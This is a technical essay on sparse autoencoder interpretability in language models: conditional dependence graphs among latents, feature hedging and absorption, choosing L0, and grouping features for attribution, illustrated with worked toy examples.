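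Latents that rarely activate together can still have similar effects. The article and possessive latents that Zhang and Wang studied have a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.02, yet their decoder directions raised the same target word. Conversely, a latent for closing brackets and a latent for variable names can appear in all the same documents and have directions at right angles.

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) compares latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small by the tokens that occur together near their strong activations. Clustering latents this way found punctuation patterns and code-like templates that clustering by decoder cosine did not. The test used a small synthetic corpus, and the paper presents its method as a complement to other ways of comparing latents.

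### Conditional dependence

The bracket and variable-name latents may correlate only because both fire in code. Conditional dependence is whatever dependence remains between two features once the others are taken into account. With a single third feature c, partial correlation measures it as

r_ab·c = (r_ab − r_ac · r_bc) / √( (1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²) ).

Let a be the bracket latent, b the variable-name latent and c a latent for code. Suppose a and b each correlate at 0.8 with c and at 0.64 with each other. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the code latent accounts for the whole correlation between a and b. If a and b correlated at 0.8 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44, and the code latent would account for only part of the correlation.

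*How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) gives the general formula for partial correlation with any set of conditioning variables. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. SAE activations are mostly zero and far from Gaussian, so a partial correlation of zero between them only rules out a remaining linear relationship.

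Conditioning on every other latent directly would require inverting a covariance matrix with one row per latent, which is impossible with fewer samples than latents. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso*, replace the inversion with one regression for each variable. The regression for variable a chooses coefficients θ that minimise

(1/n)‖X_a − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖₁, with θ_a = 0,

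where X holds n observations of all the variables and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The second term is the lasso penalty, which sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. The variables with non-zero coefficients become a's neighbours in the graph. In the first bracket example, with variables scaled to variance 1 and λ = 0.2, the code latent gets a coefficient of 0.7 and the variable-name latent gets zero, so the graph links brackets to code and not to variable names.

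*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, builds such graphs over SAE latents in three steps:

1. **Screen pairs by shared support.** A latent's support is the set of inputs on which it fires. A dictionary of 131,072 latents has about 8.6 billion pairs, and most of them share little or no support. Keeping only pairs that do share support leaves each latent with a manageable list of candidate neighbours.
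2. **Regress each latent on its candidates with a lasso.** A candidate that predicts the latent only through another candidate should get a coefficient of zero.
3. **Calibrate the edges against resampled nulls.** Repeating the procedure on data in which any real dependence has been destroyed shows how many edges chance alone produces.

The paper applies this estimator to SAEs for Google's Gemma models on FineWeb (a collection of web text) and WMDP-bio (a biology corpus associated with a benchmark of hazardous knowledge). The graphs were sparse and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods linked latents with related meanings. Neither decoder cosine nor raw activation correlation explained the graphs well, so an analyst cannot assume that these simpler scores will recover the same edges. The edges are not necessarily a better guide to the network's computation, though, because the estimator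 uses only activations.

#### Edges that conditioning can add or hide

Conditioning on a feature can create dependence between other features as well as remove it. Suppose dog and bird latents are uncorrelated, but each correlates at 0.5 with an animal latent. Their partial correlation given the animal latent is −0.25/0.75, or about −0.33. If a text is known to be about an animal, evidence for a dog makes a bird less likely. An edge between the two latents in a partial-correlation graph would reflect this real statistical dependence, but neither latent need affect the other.

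Screening can remove such a pair before the regression runs. *Sure Screening for Gaussian Graphical Models* (2014) selects candidate neighbours by thresholding ordinary correlations, which would discard the dog and bird latents because their correlation is zero. Screening by shared support tends to discard pairs of latents that exclude each other.

If latent a has an almost exact copy, the copy predicts a so well that a's links to everything else shrink or disappear. With exact copies, the lasso solution is not unique. In the three-feature example, A2 alone, B alone or any weighted average of the two predicts A1 perfectly, with the same lasso penalty. Meinshausen and Bühlmann exclude this case from their guarantees because edges are not uniquely defined when the covariance matrix cannot be inverted. A missing edge therefore does not show that two latents are unrelated, particularly in a dictionary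 with many split concepts.

Unmeasured common causes can also add edges between features. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) shows how they add dependence among the measured variables. For SAE latents, anything in the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct could be such a cause.

### How many edges would chance produce?

The lasso penalty λ strongly affects the number of false edges. Analysts often choose the value that predicts new data best, but Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, in a simple case with only one true edge, the probability of this choice selecting a wrong neighbourhood approaches 1 as the data grow. A model can predict well despite many tiny, useless coefficients, and each of them becomes an edge in the graph. A larger penalty is safer, but the analyst still needs a way to count the false edges that remain.

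The LessWrong post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* studies a dictionary of about 131,000 latents at layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, using FineWeb text. It screens candidates by correlation rather than shared support, fits a lasso for each latent, and keeps an edge between two latents only if each one's lasso selects the other. It repeats this on 30 samples, each with a matched null run that shuffles every latent's activations separately. The shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each latent fires but breaks its relationship with the others.

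The estimated false discovery rate is the number of edges expected from the null runs divided by the number observed. For edges that appeared in at least two of the 30 repeats, it is

1,981 / 57,047 ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5%.

| Minimum number of repeats | Observed edges | Expected by chance | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
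| 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0% |

Nearly every edge in the first row could be noise, but requiring one more appearance removes most of the edges expected by chance. Requiring all 30 appearances leaves only 302 edges among 227 latents, a tiny fraction of the dictionary. The surviving groups include possessive pronouns and forms of "has been", so the strictest setting seems to retain mainly common grammatical patterns. Here too, edge strength was only weakly related to decoder cosine.

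The 3.5% estimates how many edges join unrelated latents, but it gives little information about how many correlations are indirect. Shuffling destroys every kind of dependence, including the indirect kind that the lasso is supposed to remove. If the lasso wrongly kept an edge between brackets and variable names, comparing it with the shuffled data would not expose the error, because the two latents really do correlate. Each sample had only one null run, so the zeros in the table are also rough estimates.

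### Corpus, text span, threshold and sample size

Whether two latents share an edge can depend on the corpus. Suppose half the documents in a corpus come from a programming forum. A question latent and a software latent each fire in 90% of forum documents and 10% of the others, independently within each half. Both then fire in 41% of all documents instead of the 25% expected under independence, giving a correlation of 0.64. The correlation is zero within the forum documents and within the others.

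Jiang and colleagues found a real example of this in the Pile, a large mixed text corpus. Latents for questions and answers occurred with latents for software, and by inspection they traced this pair to StackExchange-style discussions. Biographical latents occurred with latents for category labels because Wikipedia articles contain both. The workshop paper likewise found some structure common to FineWeb and WMDP-bio and some specific to each corpus.

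A dictionary may also fit one corpus better than another. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition that pairs of latents should satisfy in an optimal SAE. For an SAE trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, more pairs broke the condition as the test text became less similar to the training text. An analyst explaining medical prompts should therefore use medical text to measure dependence between features, even if someone has already published a dependence graph for the same SAE.

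Measured overlap also depends on the span of text used. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) measures Jaccard overlap in a biology textbook by sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter. A latent counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold set for that latent, and in a chapter if it is present in any of the chapter's sentences. Two latents that fire once per chapter, always in different sentences, have an overlap of 0 by sentence and 1 by chapter. Long spans suit questions about topics. Token-level overlap is usually more relevant for explaining one predicted word, although attention can combine latents from different tokens.

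Latents differ widely in scale, so each needs its own activation threshold. Balcells and colleagues count a latent as active when it reaches 20% of its own maximum. The result therefore depends on the most extreme token in the sample. If a latent usually fires at strength 5 and its maximum is 20, the threshold is 4 and most of its firings count. A single new token at strength 30 raises the threshold to 6, and most of them stop counting. Repeating the analysis at several thresholds would reveal edges that depend on where the threshold happens to fall.

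Rare latents also require very large samples. Two independent latents that each fire once in 10,000 tokens would fire together on only 0.1 tokens on average in a sample of 10 million, so an analyst who sees no joint firings can conclude almost nothing about whether they exclude each other. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious. They found that moving from 10 million to 100 million tokens barely changed their similarity matrices overall, but the values for a few rare pairs could still have changed a lot.

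### From co-activation to causal edges

When two dependent latents are in different layers, the earlier one can affect the later one, but not the reverse. Balcells and colleagues linked latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, comparing about six billion pairs. One chain of latents for panic and fear ran through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between neighbours. In such a chain, the network is probably carrying information forward rather than computing it again at every layer.

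Balcells and colleagues also looked for combinations of latents that resemble logic gates. A latent for Estonia fired almost only when two earlier latents both fired, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, with a focus on Estonia. This resembles an AND gate, but the same pattern would appear if the later latent depended on only one of the two and the other happened to fire alongside it. When they ablated earlier latents, the effects on later ones were only weakly related to the Pearson correlations.

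*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a lasso to predict later components from earlier ones. On a benchmark of networks with known circuits, this method recovered the structure about as accurately as intervention-based methods and ran faster. That test used model components such as attention heads, and the evidence for SAE latents is a qualitative case study. Yin and colleagues call the result a "dependency skeleton", a map of the strongest dependencies, and do not claim to estimate the causal effect of each edge. Winnicki and colleagues treat dependency and causal effect separately by building a second graph with a transcoder, a sparse model that maps activations at one layer to those at the next.

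A study outside language modelling appears to report much closer agreement between co-activation and causation. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated 120 latents in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, and recorded which latents in later layers changed. Between 91% and 95% of these causal targets were also targets in an earlier graph based on PMI. He takes this as validation of both methods.

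The comparison cannot support that conclusion. The two graphs had no source latents in common, so no individual edge could appear in both. The overlap only concerns which latents receive at least one edge from somewhere, and in the PMI graph nearly all of them do:

| Layers | PMI targets out of 4,608 latents | Overlap expected by chance | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
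| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

The causal targets overlap with the PMI targets only slightly more than a random set of latents would. The largest difference, 1.6 percentage points, is about two standard errors. It might shrink if the calculation left out latents that never fire, since these cannot be targets in either graph.

The ablations showed whether removing a source latent weakened or strengthened its target, which cannot be inferred from a positive PMI score. Removal weakened the target in about 80% of the causal edges and strengthened it in the rest. To test whether co-activation predicts causal edges, a researcher would have to use the same source latents in both graphs, compare individual source–target pairs, and check the agreement against random pairs of latents that fire equally often.

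## Checking whether the dictionary has already mixed correlated concepts

Dependence scores are computed from the SAE's latents. If training has already put two correlated concepts into one latent, no such score can separate them.

The three-feature example is an extreme case. Suppose A1, A2 and B are orthogonal unit vectors in activation space. Every natural activation is then either zero or the sum of all three. An SAE can reconstruct both perfectly with one latent that points along the sum. This solution is also sparser, because one latent with activation √3 ≈ 1.73 replaces three latents with activation 1. Zeroing the latent lowers F from 0.5 to 0, which hides B's opposing effect, just as grouping all three features would. A larger dictionary would not help, because no natural input separates the three.

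Most real concepts sometimes appear separately. SAE training can still mix them if the dictionary has too few latents, one concept implies another, or the SAE activates the wrong number of latents per token.

### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few latents for all the concepts, a latent can often lower the reconstruction error by representing one concept plus a little of a correlated one. The paper calls this hedging.

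The simplest case has one latent and two concepts. Let f1 (animal) and f2 (dog) be directions of length 1 at right angles. Suppose 30% of inputs contain only animal, 10% contain both, and the rest contain neither. Chanin and colleagues plot the loss for these rates, and its minimum can also be worked out by hand. Let the latent's direction be l = c·f1 + s·f2, with c² + s² = 1. If the SAE reads and writes along l and has no bias, it reconstructs an activation a as (l·a)l, with squared error ‖a‖² − (l·a)². This is 1 − c² for animal alone and 2 − (c + s)² = 1 − 2cs for both, so the average error is

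E = 0.3(1 − c²) + 0.1(1 − 2cs).

| Latent | c | s | Error, animal only | Error, both | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure animal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Best mixture | 0.957 | 0.290 | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |
| Equal mixture | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 |

Adding a little of the dog direction reduces the error on dogs in proportion to s, while the error on other animals grows only with s². Some mixing therefore always pays. The best angle θ between the latent and f1 satisfies

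tan 2θ = 2·P(both) / (P(f1) − P(f2)),

which is 0.2/0.3 here. If dogs made up three quarters of the animals instead of one quarter, the best latent would be close to an equal mixture (c = 0.763, s = 0.646).

This simplified model would mix even independent concepts, because they sometimes occur together by chance. Chanin and colleagues therefore also trained single-latent SAEs with biases. When the concepts were independent, the latent contained only f1, and the bias absorbed the average amount of f2. When f2 appeared in a fifth of the inputs containing f1 and in no others, the latent contained about a quarter as much f2 as f1, close to the 0.24 predicted by the formula above.

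A sparsity penalty did not prevent this mixing, because a latent that mixes animal and dog fires on the same inputs as a pure animal latent. When f2 could also appear alone, a strong enough penalty helped, since the mixed latent would then fire on extra inputs. When the concepts were negatively correlated, the latent picked up a negative amount of f2, and the penalty made no difference. SAEs with two latents recovered both concepts whether the correlation was positive or negative.

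To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained it and an unextended copy on the same 250 million additional tokens. If an old latent contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how much the old latents' decoder directions differed between the two SAEs along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the difference along 64 random directions.

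The tests used SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, with Llama-3.2-1B as a check. The measure was much higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it stayed above zero even in the widest. It may also count some harmless changes, such as when a latent for a letter narrows to lower case because a new latent now represents the capital.

In one case, they added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent whose component along the new latent's direction fell most fires on "rel", an attribute used in these links and in links to other kinds of file. This is the pattern expected from hedging when one concept is general and the other is specific.

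### Absorption

Giving the concept "dog" its own latent removes the reason for hedging but makes absorption possible. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that when the general latent does not activate on a specific case, the specific latent also represents the general concept.

Training for sparsity provably favors absorption. Suppose latent 1 has encoder direction f1 − δ·f2 and decoder direction f1, while latent 2 has encoder direction f2 and decoder direction f2 + δ·f1. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the latents go from representing one concept each to complete absorption.

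| Input | Share of inputs | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | f1 |
| Animal and dog | 0.1 | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f1 + (f2 + δ·f1) = f1 + f2 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the average total activation is 0.3 + 0.1(2 − δ), which falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as δ rises from 0 to 1. In the proof, latent 2's decoder direction can grow longer. Many SAEs fix that length at 1, which would raise the average at δ = 1 to about 0.44, still below 0.5.

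Absorption can reverse the sign of a dependence score. In this example, the animal and dog concepts have a correlation of 0.41. After full absorption, their latents never fire together and have a correlation of −0.22. An analyst would conclude that the concepts exclude each other, although every dog is an animal.

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B seems to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false firings, is 0.81 out of 1. The latent does not fire on "short", although the model can name the word's first letter and a linear probe detects it. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes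 a similar amount of "starts with S".

Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing the latent's component along the probe direction before repeating the ablation almost eliminated the effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information inside a latent whose obvious label is the word "short".

Their absorption rate is the number of detected absorptions divided by the number of examples that the probe classifies correctly. They count an absorption only if all the main latents for the letter are inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has clearly the largest ablation effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries.

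The rate probably understates the problem, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or the general latent fires weakly. In a toy model where the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model outputs its answer.

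Feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary divides one concept among several latents, can be harmless. In one SAE, separate latents represented tokens starting with "l" and "L". Chanin and colleagues detect this by training probes limited to a few latents. Allowing a second latent raised the F1 score for this letter by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. The two latents cover the concept well, so grouping them would recover it. With absorption, the missing cases may be scattered over many single-word latents, so that no small group covers them all.

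| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Latents | One concept lacks its own latent | Both concepts have latents |
| Typical relationship | Any correlation, positive or negative | A specific concept that implies a general one |
| Effect on the weights | The same latent reads and writes both concepts | The general latent excludes the specific concept, and the specific latent writes both |
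| Wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |

Changing the width alone therefore exchanges one problem for the other.

### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix concepts if the SAE cannot activate enough of them at once. L0 is the average number of active latents per token, and researchers usually treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 has a correct value, at least approximately.

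In one experiment, five artificial concepts were each present in 40% of inputs, so an input contained two on average. One concept was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each included a positive component of that concept, even though training started from the correct solution. Negative correlations produced negative components. A latent for French poetry could therefore contain a negative component of Harry Potter, because texts about one rarely mention the other.

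In a larger test with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had errors in every latent. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed concepts, but many of its latents were correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with exactly the right directions. Choosing the dictionary with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity can therefore lead to the wrong one. Correcting the L0 late in training repaired an SAE whose L0 had started too high, but only partly repaired one whose L0 had started too low.

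#### A proxy for the correct L0

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a proxy based on decoder projections. For a batch of b activations x, the analyst subtracts the decoder bias and projects each activation onto every decoder direction:

z_i(x) = (x − b_dec) · d_i.

To compute the score s_n, the analyst sorts all projections in the batch from largest to smallest and takes the value at position n·b. Most concepts are absent from any one input, so most clean latents should have projections near zero. Latents that mix many concepts project more strongly onto unrelated inputs, which raises s_n. The rank n should be well above any plausible L0, and setting it to about half the number of latents worked best in language models. The analyst trains SAEs at several L0 values and looks for the lowest score, or for the "elbow" just before the score rises steeply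 at low L0.

In the 50-concept test, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the elbow was at an L0 of about 200. Probes limited to a few latents also performed best near that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Most of the published SAEs the paper surveyed had an L0 below 100, which suggests that many of them mix correlated concepts.

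An L0 of 200 is probably not right for every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. *A is for Absorption* found the best first-letter latents at a much lower L0, about 25 to 50 in the first half of the same model and 50 to 100 in the second, and the best value varied from letter to letter. These results come from different SAEs and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they make a single correct L0 less plausible. The proxy is most reliable as a warning that L0 is too low. At high L0 it sometimes stays flat, especially for SAEs that learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

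### Overlap in the network itself

Both the toy models and the proxy assume that the network stores concepts in directions at or near right angles to each other. If so, closely aligned latents are suspicious. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) gives a reason the network might place related concepts close together.

They trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. Unlike an SAE, these models have far fewer internal dimensions than words, so they stand in for a network that stores many concepts in a small space. If word i has direction w_i and f_i is 1 when the word is present, the model reconstructs it as

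ReLU(‖w_i‖²·f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j)·f_j + b_i),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The sum is interference from other words. The usual account of superposition treats interference as noise, which a network reduces by keeping directions far apart and filtering out what remains. But if December and Christmas often appear together, interference from December helps to reconstruct Christmas. A negative bias b_i limits false alarms when December appears alone.

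The clearest example is "Beatles". The model could hardly reconstruct the word when given it alone, but explained more than half of its variance in real passages. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle that matched how often the months occur together.

This arrangement also allows smaller weights. In an idealised comparison, storing 10,000 words separately needs a squared weight norm of about 10,000, while projecting them onto 200 shared directions needs only 200. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, should therefore favour overlap. Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words in models with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back.

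A two-layer transformer formed similar clusters, but it was trained to list the words seen so far, a task that directly rewards storing which words occur together. Large language models do show clusters and circles of related concepts, so the explanation is plausible for them, but these experiments do not establish it.

Close decoder directions alone therefore don't show that SAE training went wrong, or that the network represents each concept accurately. The small models placed even poorly reconstructed words in sensible clusters, because they used only what those words shared with their neighbours. A network's computation can also shape its geometry. Prieto and colleagues found that a network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) arranged numbers in a circle, although no two numbers were correlated in the training data. The network was using the numbers'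 sines and cosines to calculate the answer.

### Matryoshka dictionaries and other remedies

A matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. With nested sizes m1 < m2 < …, its main loss is

Σ_m β_m(‖a − â_m‖² + λS_m),

where â_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, S_m is their sparsity penalty and β_m is the weight on that level. In the standard version, every β_m is 1. The smallest level has to reconstruct the activation without help from the specific latents, so if "starts with S" went silent on "short", the error at that level would rise. This discourages absorption. But each inner level is also a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries hedge.

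Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts it. *Feature Hedging* proposes choosing the β weights so that the two errors cancel. In a toy model with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. When the specific concepts had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise left some hedging of the most common concept and some absorption of the rarest.

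On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained dictionaries with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These dictionaries did better than standard and matryoshka SAEs on tests of probing, splitting and removing one concept without affecting others. But larger weights on the inner levels did better on a test of removing unwanted correlations from a probe, and the researchers could not explain why.

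Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, address a different fault, dead latents, which never fire. They vary the sparsity penalty from latent to latent and add a penalty on squared activations, which makes the solution more stable when decoder directions overlap. In a synthetic test with strongly overlapping directions, more than 95% of latents died at typical sparsity levels in SAEs that keep only the k largest activations, compared with about 41% under the new method. Fewer dead latents may mean less hedging, because a mostly dead dictionary has far fewer working latents than its nominal size. However, the method does not directly prevent latents from mixing concepts, and Chaudhry and colleagues note that squared penalties of this kind tend to group correlated features.

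Some SAEs explicitly push decoder directions apart to reduce absorption. If the network itself stores related concepts close together, this constraint could make the dictionary less faithful to the network.

### Checks before grouping

The easiest check is to compare published dictionaries for the same layer at several widths and sparsity levels. Hedging is likely if a latent in a narrow dictionary contains part of a direction that has its own latent in a wider one. Absorption is more likely if a general latent fires on an example in the narrow dictionary but not in a wider or sparser one. Separately trained dictionaries do not always have matching latents, even when they differ only in training seed. Adding latents to one SAE, as in the hedging experiments, avoids most of this problem but requires more training.

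To find missed firings, the analyst needs labelled examples of the concept and a probe for it. The useful cases are those that the probe classifies correctly but on which the supposed latent is silent or unusually weak. If p is the probe direction, latent i supplies a share

z_i(d_i · p) / (a · p)

of the activation's component along p, where z_i is now the latent's activation. Chanin and colleagues suggest this calculation as a replacement for ablation, since it takes less computing and works at every layer. It shows where the information is, but not whether the model uses it. A latent with a large share on the missed cases belongs on the list of candidates for grouping with the general latent, even if the two never fire together.

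The analyst can then compute s_n for each available sparsity level and plot the projections. A wide spread around zero suggests that many latents mix concepts. For an individual latent, comparing its encoder and decoder may help identify the cause of the mixing, because hedging changes both in the same way and absorption does not. Other things can also make them differ, however.

If two latents' decoder directions stay close across dictionaries of different widths and sparsity levels, and their concepts often occur together in the text, the overlap is more likely to come from the network than from the dictionary. This is weak evidence, because all the dictionaries learned from similarly correlated text and could share the same error.

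## Grouping or pruning features before attribution

Even a good dictionary may contain dozens of latents that fire together and seem to represent much the same thing. Scoring them separately spreads the credit for one function over many small scores. An analyst can shorten the list of features to score by grouping, which gives several features a single score, or by pruning, which leaves some out.

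To group features, the analyst has to choose a similarity measure, a clustering method, a number of groups and a way to score each group. The similarity measure probably matters most, because no clustering method can separate features that look identical on the measure it uses.

### Similar in activation, direction or effect

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) defines three kinds of similarity. If h_j is the activation of latent j, the activation similarity of latents j and k is

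ρ(j, k) = E[h_j·h_k] / √( E[h_j²]·E[h_k²] ).

Activation similarity is 0 for latents that never fire together and 1 for latents whose activations are always proportional. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two latents' decoder directions. Causal similarity is the cosine between the output changes caused by removing each latent, taken over many inputs. Activation and decoder similarity can vary independently, even when the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, so neither can substitute for the other.

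Causal similarity depends on both. If the network responds to small changes in the same way on every input, with slopes J, then

s(j, k) = ρ(j, k) · cos(J·d_j, J·d_k).

Two latents are causally similar on this measure only if they fire together and push the output the same way. The cosine cannot exceed 1 in size, so s cannot exceed ρ, and latents that push the output the same way at different times score low. The article and possessive latents that Zhang and Wang studied are probably an example. This hardly matters when explaining one prompt, but an analyst who wants to remove a function from the model needs both latents.

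In the three-feature example, suppose the decoder directions are at right angles to each other, and the slope of F is 2 for each A feature and −1.5 for B.

| Pair | Activation similarity | Decoder similarity | Causal similarity from slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A1 and B | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the last column separates the pair that belongs together from the pair that doesn't, because it uses slopes for switching an A feature on. Removing either A feature alone changes nothing, so a similarity computed from actual removals would be undefined for A1 and A2.

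### Clusters from co-activation and from decoder directions

Clarke and colleagues grouped SAE latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B by co-activation. They computed the Jaccard overlap of each pair, linked the pairs above a cut-off, and treated each connected set of latents as a cluster. They searched for a cut-off that kept the largest cluster to at most 200 latents, so the size of the clusters was partly their own choice. It also depended on details of the data. In Gemma, many latents fired on the marker that opens each text, which pushed the cut-off very high until the researchers excluded such markers.

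Most latents were not in any cluster, and wider SAEs had fewer and smaller clusters. One cluster contained a latent for the day of the week and another for whether the token included a space. Another cluster had latents for separate meanings of the word "how" ("how are you?" and "how tough this is"), which fired together when the meaning was ambiguous. These clusters help show which latents to interpret together, but they are less suitable as units of attribution because different meanings of a word may well make different continuations more likely.

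HDBSCAN, a common choice for clustering decoder directions, groups points that lie close together and labels the rest as noise. The analyst does not have to set the number of groups. In GPT-2 small, it found a cluster of latents for compass directions and another for days of the week plus "yesterday". But it labelled more than 90% of latents as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and it clustered only about 35% of latents in the best layer of GPT-2 small. The compass cluster also puts "northern" and "southern" together, so it does not help explain why the model wrote one and not the other.

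Some decoder clusters contain redundant latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined clusters of more than three latents in published SAEs and counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variation in each cluster's directions. The median cluster had 2.18 times as many latents as dimensions in GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many in Mistral-7B. At those ratios, a cluster of ten latents would still need about five or six dimensions, so a single score for the cluster would discard a lot of information.

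The Mistral clusters came from linking every pair of latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, so a chain of links can put two dissimilar latents in the same cluster. If latent 1 is 60 degrees from latent 2, and latent 2 is 60 degrees from latent 3, then latents 1 and 3 can be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.5. Co-activation clusters have the same weakness, since two latents can share a cluster without ever firing together.

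Decoder similarity is even less informative across layers. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two latents can jointly activate a later one even if neither has a decoder direction close to that of the later latent.

### Supernodes drawn by hand

Analysts who trace circuits usually group features by their role on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent in the transcoder reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each graph's nodes are the input tokens, the latents active at each token, the candidate outputs and the reconstruction errors. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, with the model's attention patterns held fixed.

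Even after pruning, a graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues combined nodes into supernodes by hand. In one example, an 18-layer model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" as "NDAG". Three latents responded to "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. The researchers grouped them into one supernode because only the word's initial D mattered on this prompt and all three latents had positive edges to the same later nodes. On a prompt about capitalisation, the three latents might need separate nodes.

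Ameisen and colleagues generally wanted the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign. The sign rule would keep B apart from A1 and A2. They allowed members that also respond to unrelated things, such as a latent in their "Michael Jordan" supernode that fires more strongly on "synergy". They tried automatic clustering by decoder vectors and by graph edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their supernodes were and left readers to judge.

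### Attribution profiles in ADAG

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates this step by comparing features by what activates them and how they affect the output. Its features are MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though the method also works with latents. A gradient-based trace first discards neurons that contribute less than 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens.

Each remaining neuron gets an attribution profile made of two lists. If the neuron has activation m on a prompt with token embeddings x_1, …, x_n, and the candidate next tokens have scores y_1, …, y_5, the lists are

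input attribution: x_i · ∂m/∂x_i for each input token i,

output contribution: m · ∂y_j/∂m for each candidate j.

The lists cover the whole prompt because a neuron's causes and effects are often far from the token on which it fires. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers.

To compare two neurons, ADAG takes the cosine a of their input attributions and the cosine c of their output contributions, sets negative values to zero, and computes the harmonic mean

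2ac / (a + c).

The harmonic mean is high only if both cosines are high. If two neurons respond to similar words (a = 0.9) but have somewhat opposed effects (c = −0.3), an ordinary average would give 0.3, but the harmonic mean is 0. ADAG then averages the result over the prompts on which the trace kept both neurons.

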